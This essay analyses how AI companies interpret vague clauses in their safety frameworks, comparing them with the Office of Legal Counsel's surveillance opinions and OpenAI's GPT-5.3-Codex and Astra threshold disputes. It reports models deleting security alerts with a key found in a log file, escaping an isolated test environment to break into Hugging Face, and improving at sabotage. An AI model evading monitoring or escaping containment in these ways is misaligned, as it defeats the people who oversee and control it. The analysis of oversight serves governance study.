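Some requirements become looser if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker protections. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with frameworks referred, directly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. For example, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows it to adjust security levels when a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security".

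OpenAI attaches more conditions. It may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. The promise to acknowledge the change is unusually specific. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, with redactions where necessary, but it does not promise as specifically to announce how it reads "meaningfully".

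Anthropic has changed how its commitments depend on competitors. Under its May 2025 policy, its safeguards applied by default, but it could relax them if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Some of its newer commitments aim to keep it in line with those recommendations, but they apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

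The argument for such clauses is that one developer's caution achieves little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

Williams and colleagues find the basic argument intuitively reasonable, but they show that a company would have to establish three things before relying on it. The first is that the rival's model has crossed a threshold. This is hard to establish even for a developer's own model. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while still working out whether the model required them. The second is that the rival's safeguards are weaker, which is hard to check because rivals keep some of them confidential. The third is that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the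 total risk. It could do so if harm grows with the number of users, or if someone can combine two models to do what neither could do alone. Even if each company's estimate is right, small increases can accumulate as companies respond to one another.

### How much outsiders can hold companies to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI measured how much twelve companies' frameworks commit them to do. They scored each company against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

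The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices together would score 75% and the median was 20%. In analysing and evaluating risk, the best practices together would score only 28%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and a reader would need that definition to apply a phrase like "sufficiently minimize".

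Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pausing development. It was also unclear who made the final decision or had a veto. They concluded that outsiders would find it hard to predict a company's decisions or to tell whether it had kept its commitments.

The scores involve subjective judgment, and they record whether a commitment appears in a document, not whether it is good or whether the company follows it. The criteria are based on an earlier proposal by some of the study's researchers, and the study acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The finding about discretionary wording depends less on the scoring system, because readers can check the quoted clauses themselves.

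### The case for flexible wording

Developers have to write thresholds before the capabilities exist. Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be needed. A precise test may turn out to be too easy, and a developer that follows it exactly could then miss a danger.

Frameworks also age quickly. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI's framework largely dated to 2023. It says OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it.

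Strict promises can also fail because companies abandon them. GovAI, a research organisation, judged in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company will not follow in practice. But flexibility makes the text less informative. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi called flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle and therefore paid less attention than usual to the exact wording.

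Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". To address this, it would prefer that third parties decide whether a developer's argument for safety is adequate.

The case for flexible wording is strongest when a developer is writing its framework, because it may not yet know how to define "meaningful" for future models. By the time it applies a threshold to a finished model, it has test results and must settle on some reading of the words. Uncertainty about future models is then a poor reason to withhold the definition it used.

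## Who decides what the words mean in government and in AI companies?

When a US agency is unsure what a statute permits, it can ask the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose answer usually settles the question within the executive branch. At AI companies, committees and executives decide what unclear clauses in their safety frameworks mean. The OLC has been making such internal interpretations for much longer, and its surveillance opinions show how much it matters who may read an opinion and who may challenge it.

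### How an OLC opinion gets its force

The White House and the senior lawyers of government agencies send legal questions to the Office of Legal Counsel. According to its *Best Practices for OLC Opinions* (2005), the office advises only the executive branch, so Congress, the courts and private citizens cannot ask it what a law means. It mainly produces written opinions signed by its head, an assistant attorney general. The president appoints the head with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them.

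Before signing an opinion, the office normally hears from the agencies with an interest in the question and has a second senior lawyer check the draft. It gives great weight to its past opinions, although it can withdraw them, so an opinion written for one agency tends to govern the next agency with the same problem.

The Office of Legal Counsel gets its authority from the attorney general. The Judiciary Act of 1789 made the attorney general the government's legal adviser, and the attorney general delegates that work to the office. Agencies follow the office's advice partly by custom and partly because the Justice Department represents most of them in court. An agency that ignored the office might find nobody willing to defend it.

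Officials also want the protection an opinion gives them. Federal prosecutors work for the same department as the OLC, and they would struggle to justify charging someone for following the department's own advice. A defendant could also argue that the government had assured him his conduct was legal, and judges sometimes accept that defence if it was reasonable for him to rely on the assurance. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder announced that the department would not prosecute interrogators who had acted in good faith and within the OLC's guidance, even though the office had withdrawn the opinions containing it.

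This protection applies only to conduct the opinion covered, and judges can still decide that the opinion was wrong. But an official can benefit from a mistaken opinion almost as much as from a correct one, so he has a reason to press for the answer he wants.

The office relies mostly on professional norms to resist such pressure. The Office of Legal Counsel's published standards commit its lawyers to "candid, independent, and principled advice", even when policymakers would prefer something else. Dawn Johnsen, a law professor who had led the office in the 1990s, pointed to ten principles that nineteen of its former lawyers wrote after one of its opinions on torture leaked. No outside body enforces these principles, which Johnsen (2007) described as setting out the best of the office's long-standing practices under both parties.

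### One lawyer's reading of the surveillance statute

In October 2001 President Bush authorised the NSA to collect the contents of some international calls and emails, as well as phone and internet metadata in bulk, without seeking approval from the FISC. Congress later ordered a review by the inspectors general, or internal watchdogs, of five departments and agencies. They examined both the programme and the legal advice behind it (Offices of the Inspectors General, 2009).

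The White House controlled who could know about the programme. According to a passage of the report on the privacy blog PogoWasRight, John Yoo was the only OLC official it gave access until early 2003, and he dealt directly with the White House. His superior, Jay Bybee, who led the office for most of that time, never had access. Yoo could therefore issue advice on the programme that the head of his office was not allowed to check.

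The order of events was also unusual. According to another passage quoted in emptywheel's *Working Thread on Warrantless Wiretapping IG Report*, Yoo wrote preliminary opinions about hypothetical surveillance in September and early October 2001. He drafted the first opinion on the actual programme only after Bush had authorised it. Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the first authorisation for "form and legality" on the day he learned of the programme.

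The NSA was already collecting communications when Yoo finished his memorandum of 2 November 2001. If he had concluded that the programme was illegal, he would have had to tell the president that he had broken the law. Even so, an opinion that follows a decision is not necessarily an excuse for it, and Yoo had already been thinking about similar surveillance.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required court orders for most domestic surveillance of this kind, and Congress had made it and the criminal wiretap laws the "exclusive means" of conducting such surveillance. Yoo argued that the Constitution gives the president power to conduct warrantless searches to protect the nation, and that reading the Act to restrict this power would make it constitutionally doubtful. Courts try to avoid such readings unless Congress has been clear, and Yoo thought it had not been. He concluded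 that the Act offered a "safe harbor", meaning that a president who obtained a court order could be confident that his surveillance was lawful, but did not have to obtain one.

But the word "exclusive" seems clear. The Act also addressed wartime, allowing surveillance without a court order for fifteen days after a declaration of war. That provision would have had little purpose if the president could ignore the Act whenever national security required it. Yoo discussed neither the provision nor the leading Supreme Court case on presidents who act against the will of Congress, in which the justices stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War.

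A colleague could have quickly raised either point. The inspectors general found that Yoo's successors identified deficiencies in his memorandum, which became critical when the department began reassessing the programme in 2003. emptywheel also quotes their finding that Yoo, Ashcroft and two White House officials had declined interviews or not responded to requests. The inspectors general could not establish how Yoo had come to deal directly with the White House, or whether Ashcroft knew everything Yoo was advising. The National Security Archive's *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009) presents the report as further support for the Archive's lawsuit to obtain the memoranda.

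### Goldsmith's review

Yoo left the Justice Department in May 2003, and the White House chose Patrick Philbin, another lawyer there, to take over his role. Philbin had doubts about the existing opinions. When Jack Goldsmith became head of the OLC that October, Philbin persuaded the vice president's lawyer, David Addington, to let Goldsmith see them too.

The two men concluded that Yoo's analysis did not support the whole programme. It had legal gaps, and it described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately, so his approval did not clearly cover them. In March 2004 they told the White House that the department could not certify the programme in its existing form.

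Ashcroft was seriously ill in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, who was acting in his place, refused to sign the renewal. Two senior White House officials then went to the hospital to ask Ashcroft for his approval, but he also refused. President Bush renewed the programme anyway, with the White House counsel's signature in place of the attorney general's. Johnsen counts the episode among the department's most dramatic troubles of those years, because several of its leaders threatened to resign. Bush then agreed to changes, and the NSA stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk until the FISC approved a version of that programme in July.

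The office corrected its own mistake, as it is supposed to, but this took more than two years and depended on Philbin getting one more lawyer admitted. The president also proceeded for a time without its approval. He changed course when he faced losing his senior law enforcement officials, and a written opinion alone might not have been enough.

Goldsmith set out a replacement theory in a memorandum of more than a hundred pages, dated 6 May 2004. He relied mainly on a resolution that Congress had passed three days after the September 2001 attacks, which authorised the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. He reasoned that armies have always intercepted enemy communications, so Congress had permitted the president to intercept al-Qaeda's. This gave the programme a stronger legal basis because the president could claim to have Congress's support.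 The theory is still open to the objection about the fifteen-day provision, which suggests that Congress did not intend even a declared war to suspend the Act for long.

His reading, like Yoo's, was secret. In *A problem of standards*, the law professor Hafetz recounts that the Bush administration first explained its legal position publicly after the *New York Times* exposed part of the programme in December 2005. The administration cited the president's constitutional powers and the 2001 resolution but continued to withhold the OLC memoranda. Readers of the explanation could not tell that the government had used a different theory for the programme's first two years, or that its own lawyers had found that theory inadequate.

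According to Hafetz, continuing concern about the legal basis after the dispute prompted the administration to bring its programmes before the FISC. One result was the court's 2004 ruling on internet metadata, which became the precedent for the phone records programme.

### Who decides at OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group is the body in OpenAI's published rules that most resembles an authority on what those rules mean. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described it as a group drawn from several parts of the company that evaluates "risk levels, thresholds, and mitigation strategies". The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets out the group's powers in detail.

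OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone he designates, appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership may reappoint them. If the group needs a final decision, the chair makes it.

Suppose OpenAI's engineers want to run a new cyber-capable agent on a few thousand of the company's own machines, and nobody is sure whether this is "large-scale internal deployment". The Safety Advisory Group would review the reports on the model and recommend a course of action. The chief executive would then decide, and he could accept the remaining risk himself. OpenAI says leadership can also act without the participation of the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

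The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board is above the chief executive. OpenAI made it an independent board committee in 2024, under the computer scientist Zico Kolter. SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* reported at the time that the committee could delay releases until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The 2025 framework describes the committee's role more loosely. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, while the board has the power to reverse decisions.

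OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may request a summary of the group's recommendations, within limits for highly sensitive information, and may report suspected violations. As written, this is much better than the arrangement for Yoo's opinions, which even the NSA's lawyers could not read. But OpenAI does not promise that the summary will explain how the group read the clause, so it may give only the group's conclusion about a model.

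OpenAI's lawyers also have a role, since they oversee updates to the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 and conduct compliance reviews under it. This could lead to two readings of similar words, because that document and the older *Preparedness Framework* use different measures of harm. The *Preparedness Framework* covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer document includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Safeguards could "sufficiently minimize" the larger danger and still leave too much of the smaller one. Neither document has a procedure for resolving a disagreement between the lawyers and the safety group, so it would probably go to the chief executive.

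These arrangements may not last, because OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that studies dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's response that the team remains.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has come closest to naming an interpreter. Version 2.2 of its policy, in force from May 2025 until February 2026, provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member whose duties included making judgment calls about how to interpret and apply the policy. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. If they chose to go ahead, they had to share the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.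 The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the trust can choose a majority of the company's directors.

The trust could therefore influence who sat on the board, but it had no stated veto over a release. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. The officer could interpret the existing text without any similar approval or consultation, so Anthropic needed broader agreement to change the policy's wording than to reinterpret it.

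Google DeepMind relied on committees. Its February 2025 framework named three that might review the company's plan when a model reached a warning level: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also review how the company carried out the framework. The document did not specify who sat on these councils or how they would settle a disagreement about the framework's wording.

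Anthropic is unusual in giving this much detail. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on whether their frameworks provided for an executive in charge of risk, and the median score was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who in other industries check whether managers follow the company's rules.

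### The four arrangements compared

The table uses the 2025 company documents described above. It describes formal powers, which may differ from what happens in practice.

| | OLC | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the interpreter | The president, with Senate consent | The chief executive or his designate | Unknown | Unknown |
| Independence from those who want the answer | Separate from the agencies that ask, but the president can dismiss its head | Members are company leaders on one-year terms | The officer is an employee and decides with the chief executive | Councils within the company; membership unknown |
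| Written reasons | Usual for formal opinions; some advice is oral | Required, in internal records | Written reports on capabilities and safeguards; reasons for readings unknown | Unknown |
| Use of precedent | Past opinions carry great weight | No stated rule for past readings | Unknown | Unknown |
| Room for dissent | Agencies can argue their case, unless secrecy excludes them | Staff can raise concerns; the group cannot block a decision | Staff could report suspected breaches anonymously | Unknown |
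| Who can overrule it | The attorney general, the president, or a court if a case arises | The chief executive, then the board | The board, through its general authority | Unknown |
| Publication | Some opinions | Reasons for major deployment decisions, with redactions; no specific duty to publish readings | Key information about evaluations and deployment; no known duty to publish readings | Unknown |

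The OLC is more independent than OpenAI's internal advisers in one important respect. An NSA official who wants permission to collect more records does not choose the lawyer who answers him, whereas OpenAI's chief executive appoints the people who advise him on whether he may release a product. The difference is smaller when the president wants the answer, as Bush did in 2001, because the president appoints the OLC's head.

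Government and AI companies also differ in how likely outsiders are to correct their readings. Courts rarely review OLC opinions on secret programmes, but judges can reject the government's reading when someone brings a case. A company's board can overrule management, but its directors have a responsibility to the company whose release is in question. Independent directors and Anthropic's trust reduce this conflict of interest but don't remove it.

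Secrecy can also defeat safeguards that seem strong. Before Yoo joined the OLC, it had a tradition of consulting agencies and checking drafts, and the White House bypassed both by deciding who could know. A company could bypass similar checks on a sensitive model by limiting access to the test results. OpenAI's rule that staff may ask for summaries would help only if they knew the group had made a decision.

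### Engineering advice or rule-making?

OpenAI could fairly reply that its safety group does a different job from the OLC. The group reads test results and recommends safeguards, much as engineers advise an airline on whether an aircraft is fit to fly. It does not tell citizens or officials what the law is, and the chief executive does not have to follow its advice.

One incident gives the objection some support. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A better reading of a clause would not have corrected that mistake.

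But OpenAI also has the group settle questions that tests cannot answer, including whether the framework covers a model in doubtful cases. For example, if everyone agreed that a new internal agent completes 15% more tasks than the last one, somebody would still have to decide whether 15% is "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". The group also assesses whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI had to decide what a disputed clause of this sort meant when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

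Hafetz argues that the controversy over hidden interpretations of surveillance law came partly from elastic standards, not only from secrecy. The word "relevant" let the government decide how far its power extended each time it applied the term. Engineers who apply "substantial" or "sufficiently" have similar discretion.

The point about binding force is harder to dismiss. At OpenAI, leadership makes "all final decisions" but the group makes the "final determination" on coverage, and the framework does not explain which prevails. If the chief executive can always overrule the group, he is the interpreting authority on most questions and the group is his adviser, but the interpretation still happens inside the company. The OLC's authority is not absolute either, since Bush renewed the surveillance programme without the department's approval.

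Whether the comparison holds therefore depends more on whether later decisions follow the first reading. Goitein counts a pronouncement as law only if it sets a standard for future conduct. OpenAI carries some determinations forward. If it distils, or compresses, a model from one below the High threshold, the new model will ordinarily need no additional safeguards unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have grown significantly. OpenAI has no equivalent rule for interpretations. The group might record that "large-scale" means more than a thousand machines and apply that number for years, which would be close to an OLC precedent. Or it might decide each case on its overall impression and never define the word. That would be less like secret law, but employees and outsiders would know even less about what the promise meant.

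OpenAI's rules for changing its *Frontier Governance Framework* may also encourage it to reinterpret the text instead of changing it. The company must present any material update to the board's safety committee and publish it, with a justification, within 30 days. The framework requires neither step if the safety group adopts a new reading of the existing words.

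## How did OpenAI read its rule on safeguards against misalignment?

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that can work on long tasks by itself. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*. The safeguards for that level include protection against misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions.

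OpenAI did not claim to have met that requirement. A note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the requirement applies only to models that can also operate independently for long periods, and the company had no evidence that this model could. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, replied that the framework contained no such condition and accused OpenAI of breaking California law.

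### The disputed row

The framework's main table has a row for each level of dangerous capability. This is a shortened version of the High cybersecurity row that OpenAI published in April 2025.

| Column | Content |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model automates whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities |
| Associated risk | (1) Attackers carry out many more cyberattacks. (2) "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that can bypass OpenAI's technical controls could leave the company unable to track other risks |
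| Safeguards | Security controls; protection against misuse "for external deployment"; protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment"; help for cyberdefence |

The condition about autonomy appears in the risk column. The safeguards column sets only one condition for misalignment protection, which is that the internal deployment must be large. The dispute is about whether the autonomy condition also limits the safeguard.

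A second table covers capabilities that OpenAI is still studying and does not yet regulate with thresholds. One row is for long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, sufficient for something like a major cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". Under "Potential response", OpenAI wrote that it would require a misalignment safeguards report if a model was High or Critical in any tracked category. Such a report sets out how harm could occur and how well the safeguards work.

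This row is also unclear. Read literally, it requires a report for every High model, including earlier models that OpenAI had treated as High in biology. But the row describes how OpenAI might respond to long-range autonomy, so it more naturally means that a High model needs the report only if it is also capable of long-range autonomy.

### The argument for OpenAI's reading

OpenAI's best argument is that safeguards against misalignment are unnecessary for a model that lacks long-range autonomy. OpenAI is supposed to match its safeguards to the ways harm could occur in a particular deployment. The High cybersecurity row calls for misuse safeguards to deal with attackers and misalignment safeguards to deal with a model that escapes the company's control. The framework describes the second danger only in conjunction with long-range autonomy. A model that loses track of its goal after an hour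 is unlikely to disable a monitoring system and keep that hidden for weeks.

Other parts of the framework support the same conclusion. The autonomy row, on its more natural reading, combines the same two conditions. The appendix on misalignment safeguards begins with models that are "able to autonomously execute a severe harm".

The rule was also ambiguous before 2026. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written when the document came out by a critic who considered the company "very untrustworthy on AI safety", listed misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cyber capability, but added "probably". A footnote said that the safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy and that "it's not clear".

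### The argument for the Midas Project's reading

One argument for the Midas Project's reading is based on the layout of the table. The framework links each set of safeguards to a capability threshold, and OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as having crossed the relevant threshold. On this argument, the risk column explains why the safeguards matter and doesn't add further tests that a model must meet before they apply.

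OpenAI also wrote conditions into the safeguards column when it wanted them. Misuse protection applies to external deployment, and misalignment protection to large-scale internal deployment. The company could have added "if the model has long-range autonomy" to the same line.

OpenAI's reading also makes some of the text redundant. If the autonomy row already requires a misalignment report for a High model with long-range autonomy, the cybersecurity row adds little by requiring protection in the same circumstances. On the Midas Project's reading, the cybersecurity row has the separate purpose of requiring extra protection for models that are good at hacking, the ones best able to break out of the systems OpenAI uses to contain and watch them. OpenAI could reply that the cybersecurity row turns a "potential" response into a firm one and specifies when it applies, which gives the row some purpose,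 though a smaller one.

The strongest textual evidence that the rule covers every High cyber model is in the appendix, which lists showing that a model lacks autonomous capability as one way to meet the misalignment standard. If the rule covered only models with long-range autonomy, none of them could meet it this way. The option makes sense if OpenAI can satisfy the rule for a High cyber model by showing that the model is not autonomous enough to be dangerous. OpenAI calls the appendix illustrative, so this evidence is not conclusive, but the High cybersecurity row is the only one in the main table that refers to the appendix.

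On balance, the Midas Project's reading fits the words better, although a careful reader could honestly have been unsure. The two readings differ mainly in the burden of proof. The Midas Project thinks OpenAI must install the safeguards unless it can show that the model lacks long-range autonomy, while OpenAI thinks it doesn't have to act until there is reason to believe the model has that autonomy.

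### How OpenAI judged the model's autonomy

OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have evidence of long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but acknowledged that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding" for this ability. It had relied on proxy tests, which measure something related, such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model performs by typing commands into a computer. A spokesperson later said that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

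thezvi reports in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that the new model scored 77.3% on TerminalBench 2.0, up from 64% for its predecessor. Without a threshold, an outsider cannot tell whether 77.3% is reassuring or alarming. OpenAI's promise to publish its capability tests covers only the tracked categories, as the critic pointed out in 2025, so it excludes long-range autonomy.

Some of the card's other evidence suggests considerable independence. In OpenAI's Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. One success in sixteen attempts counted as solving a scenario. OpenAI concluded that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, the model's first attempts set off security alerts that stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in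 a log file, used it to delete the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI fixed the flaw, and the model tried similar methods again without success. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks through tens of hours of analysis.

Other results suggest that the model was less independent. Irregular, an outside security company, gave it multi-stage attack scenarios, and it solved none of them. In Irregular's other tests, the model often asked for hints or gave up, despite instructions not to.

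Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely deceived people but was much better at sabotage than earlier models. It warned that such gains "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability". OpenAI had partly relied on such an argument to justify leaving out the safeguards. But Apollo used short tasks and instructed the model to commit the sabotage, so its results do not show that the model could have planned and hidden a long campaign.

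This evidence makes OpenAI's belief about autonomy reasonable but is far from proof. The company was similarly uncertain about the model's hacking ability but made the opposite decision. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that this was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". According to the more cautious system card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence of High capability but took its usual precaution because it could not rule that out.

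thezvi praised that decision and argued that the same approach should apply to autonomy. If OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, it should have assumed that the model had it, and the safeguards would then have been necessary even on OpenAI's own reading. The framework does not oblige the company to treat every uncertainty in this way, and it sets no formal threshold for autonomy. But the two abilities overlap. A model that automates whole cyber operations against hardened targets is already doing much of what OpenAI means by long-range autonomy. It is hard to see why the company assumed the worst about the first ability and waited for evidence of the second.

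OpenAI's conclusion therefore depended on both reading the autonomy condition into the safeguards column and treating a lack of evidence as enough to show that the condition was unmet.

For about five months, OpenAI had been running automated monitoring of its staff's use of Codex through standard tools. The monitoring took place after the model had acted, so it could reveal harmful behaviour but not prevent it. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, it did not satisfy the rule.

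### The allegation and the replies

In its note near the end of the card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that any internal deployment of a High cyber model needed the safeguards. It said its "intended meaning" was that the safeguards were required only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

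In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account of the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher contrasts this note on page 29 with the card's introduction, where OpenAI said it was "activating the associated safeguards". Someone who read only the introduction would have assumed that OpenAI had activated every safeguard in the row.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by not following its own framework. OpenAI rejected the group's interpretation and said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 10 February 2026).

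The Midas Project made two other arguments that do not depend on the table's layout. First, an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not be sure that the new one lacked this ability. Second, if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Courts often read ambiguous contract terms against the party that drafted them for a similar reason. A safety framework is not a contract, but OpenAI also wrote the text and could have changed it.

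Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that OpenAI was calling the criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan. After reading the documents, he concluded, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". thezvi agreed and reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had investigated and found the company's explanations unconvincing. Calvin and thezvi are probably right about which reading is better, but the footnote from 2025 counts against their claim that the text was clear.

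The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". It would not confirm or comment on any potential or ongoing investigation. According to Gallagher, no independent body exists to settle a dispute like this before a company releases a model.

thezvi also saw a problem with using the law against OpenAI in this case. The company was in trouble partly because it had adopted a fairly good rule and had been honest about not meeting it. A developer with no rule on misalignment would have had nothing to violate, and one that left the note out of its system card would have been harder to catch. This is a reason to be careful about penalties, since they could teach companies to promise less and explain less. It does not make OpenAI's reading any more convincing.

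### When OpenAI adopted the reading

OpenAI's phrase "intended meaning" suggests that the people who wrote the rule in April 2025 already had the condition in mind, while "recently realized" suggests that the company noticed the problem with the wording shortly before the release. Neither phrase shows when somebody decided that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the safeguards. A 2025 drafting note that mentioned the condition would support OpenAI's account. If the condition first appeared in a memo written to clear the model for release, the critics' suspicion would look justified.

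OpenAI had some warning that the row would soon matter. In its November 2025 system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it wrote that it expected models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future". It could have published its reading of the row then, more than two months before it released the model that depended on that reading.

Outsiders could first see OpenAI's reading of the rule on 5 February, the day of the release. But the safeguard concerns internal deployment, and staff had been using the model before then. In a post that thezvi quotes, OpenAI's developers wrote that the Codex team had used early versions to debug training and manage deployment. Any duty to protect against misalignment would have begun when this internal use became large-scale, which may have been some time before the release. OpenAI's public defence relied on the model's limited autonomy,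 not on a claim that internal use was small.

OpenAI applied the same reading, which it had first presented as a clarification, to its next major model. In the March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI again reported no evidence of long-range autonomy. It had somewhat better support for this finding than before, because monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex in internal use had shown "limited coherence and goal sustenance". GPT-5.3-Codex was an earlier model, but OpenAI considered the two similar in capability. The section on misalignment did not repeat the note about ambiguous wording, so someone who started with the March card could have missed that the requirement was in dispute.

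Later events gave more reason to doubt the proxy tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model. That July, after OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked "where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

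In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI defines "loss of control" to include a model evading its developer's controls, which is the danger the disputed safeguard is meant to address. But that definition does not settle when the older *Preparedness Framework* requires protection against this danger. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had rewritten the older framework, which gave the company a chance to write the autonomy condition into the safeguards column or drop it.

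## How did OpenAI apply its "Critical" cyber threshold?

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to stop developing a model that reaches Critical, the level above High, until it has worked out stronger protections. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it released the model two days later.

OpenAI said it had paused only some of the work on Astra. Whether it kept its promise depends on how one reads a few phrases in one row of the framework's table.

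### The Critical row

A model meets OpenAI's threshold if it can do either of two things. The first is to find zero-days and write exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", using suitable tools but no human help. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, an exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw, and a hardened system is one whose owner has given it extra protection. The second is to plan and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from start to finish, given only a general goal.

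If a model passes either test, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

OpenAI had not settled what such a standard would contain when it wrote this in April 2025. Its appendix of example safeguards covers only the High level. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level.

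### Had the July models already crossed the line?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). According to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models* (2026), the two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable unreleased model.

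Nathan Calvin of Encode told Nolan that the unreleased model appeared to meet the Critical criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought the models had met the criteria on a plain reading, because the models had worked alone over a weekend and combined several zero-days. OpenAI did not answer the question. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report.

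Johnston also gave the best reason for doubt. The first test requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the July exploits were severe enough. A model might have to show that it could produce more severe ones, such as an exploit that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. Johnston's strict reading is more natural than a looser one in which an exploit of any severity counts, because under the looser reading the phrase would add nothing to the test.

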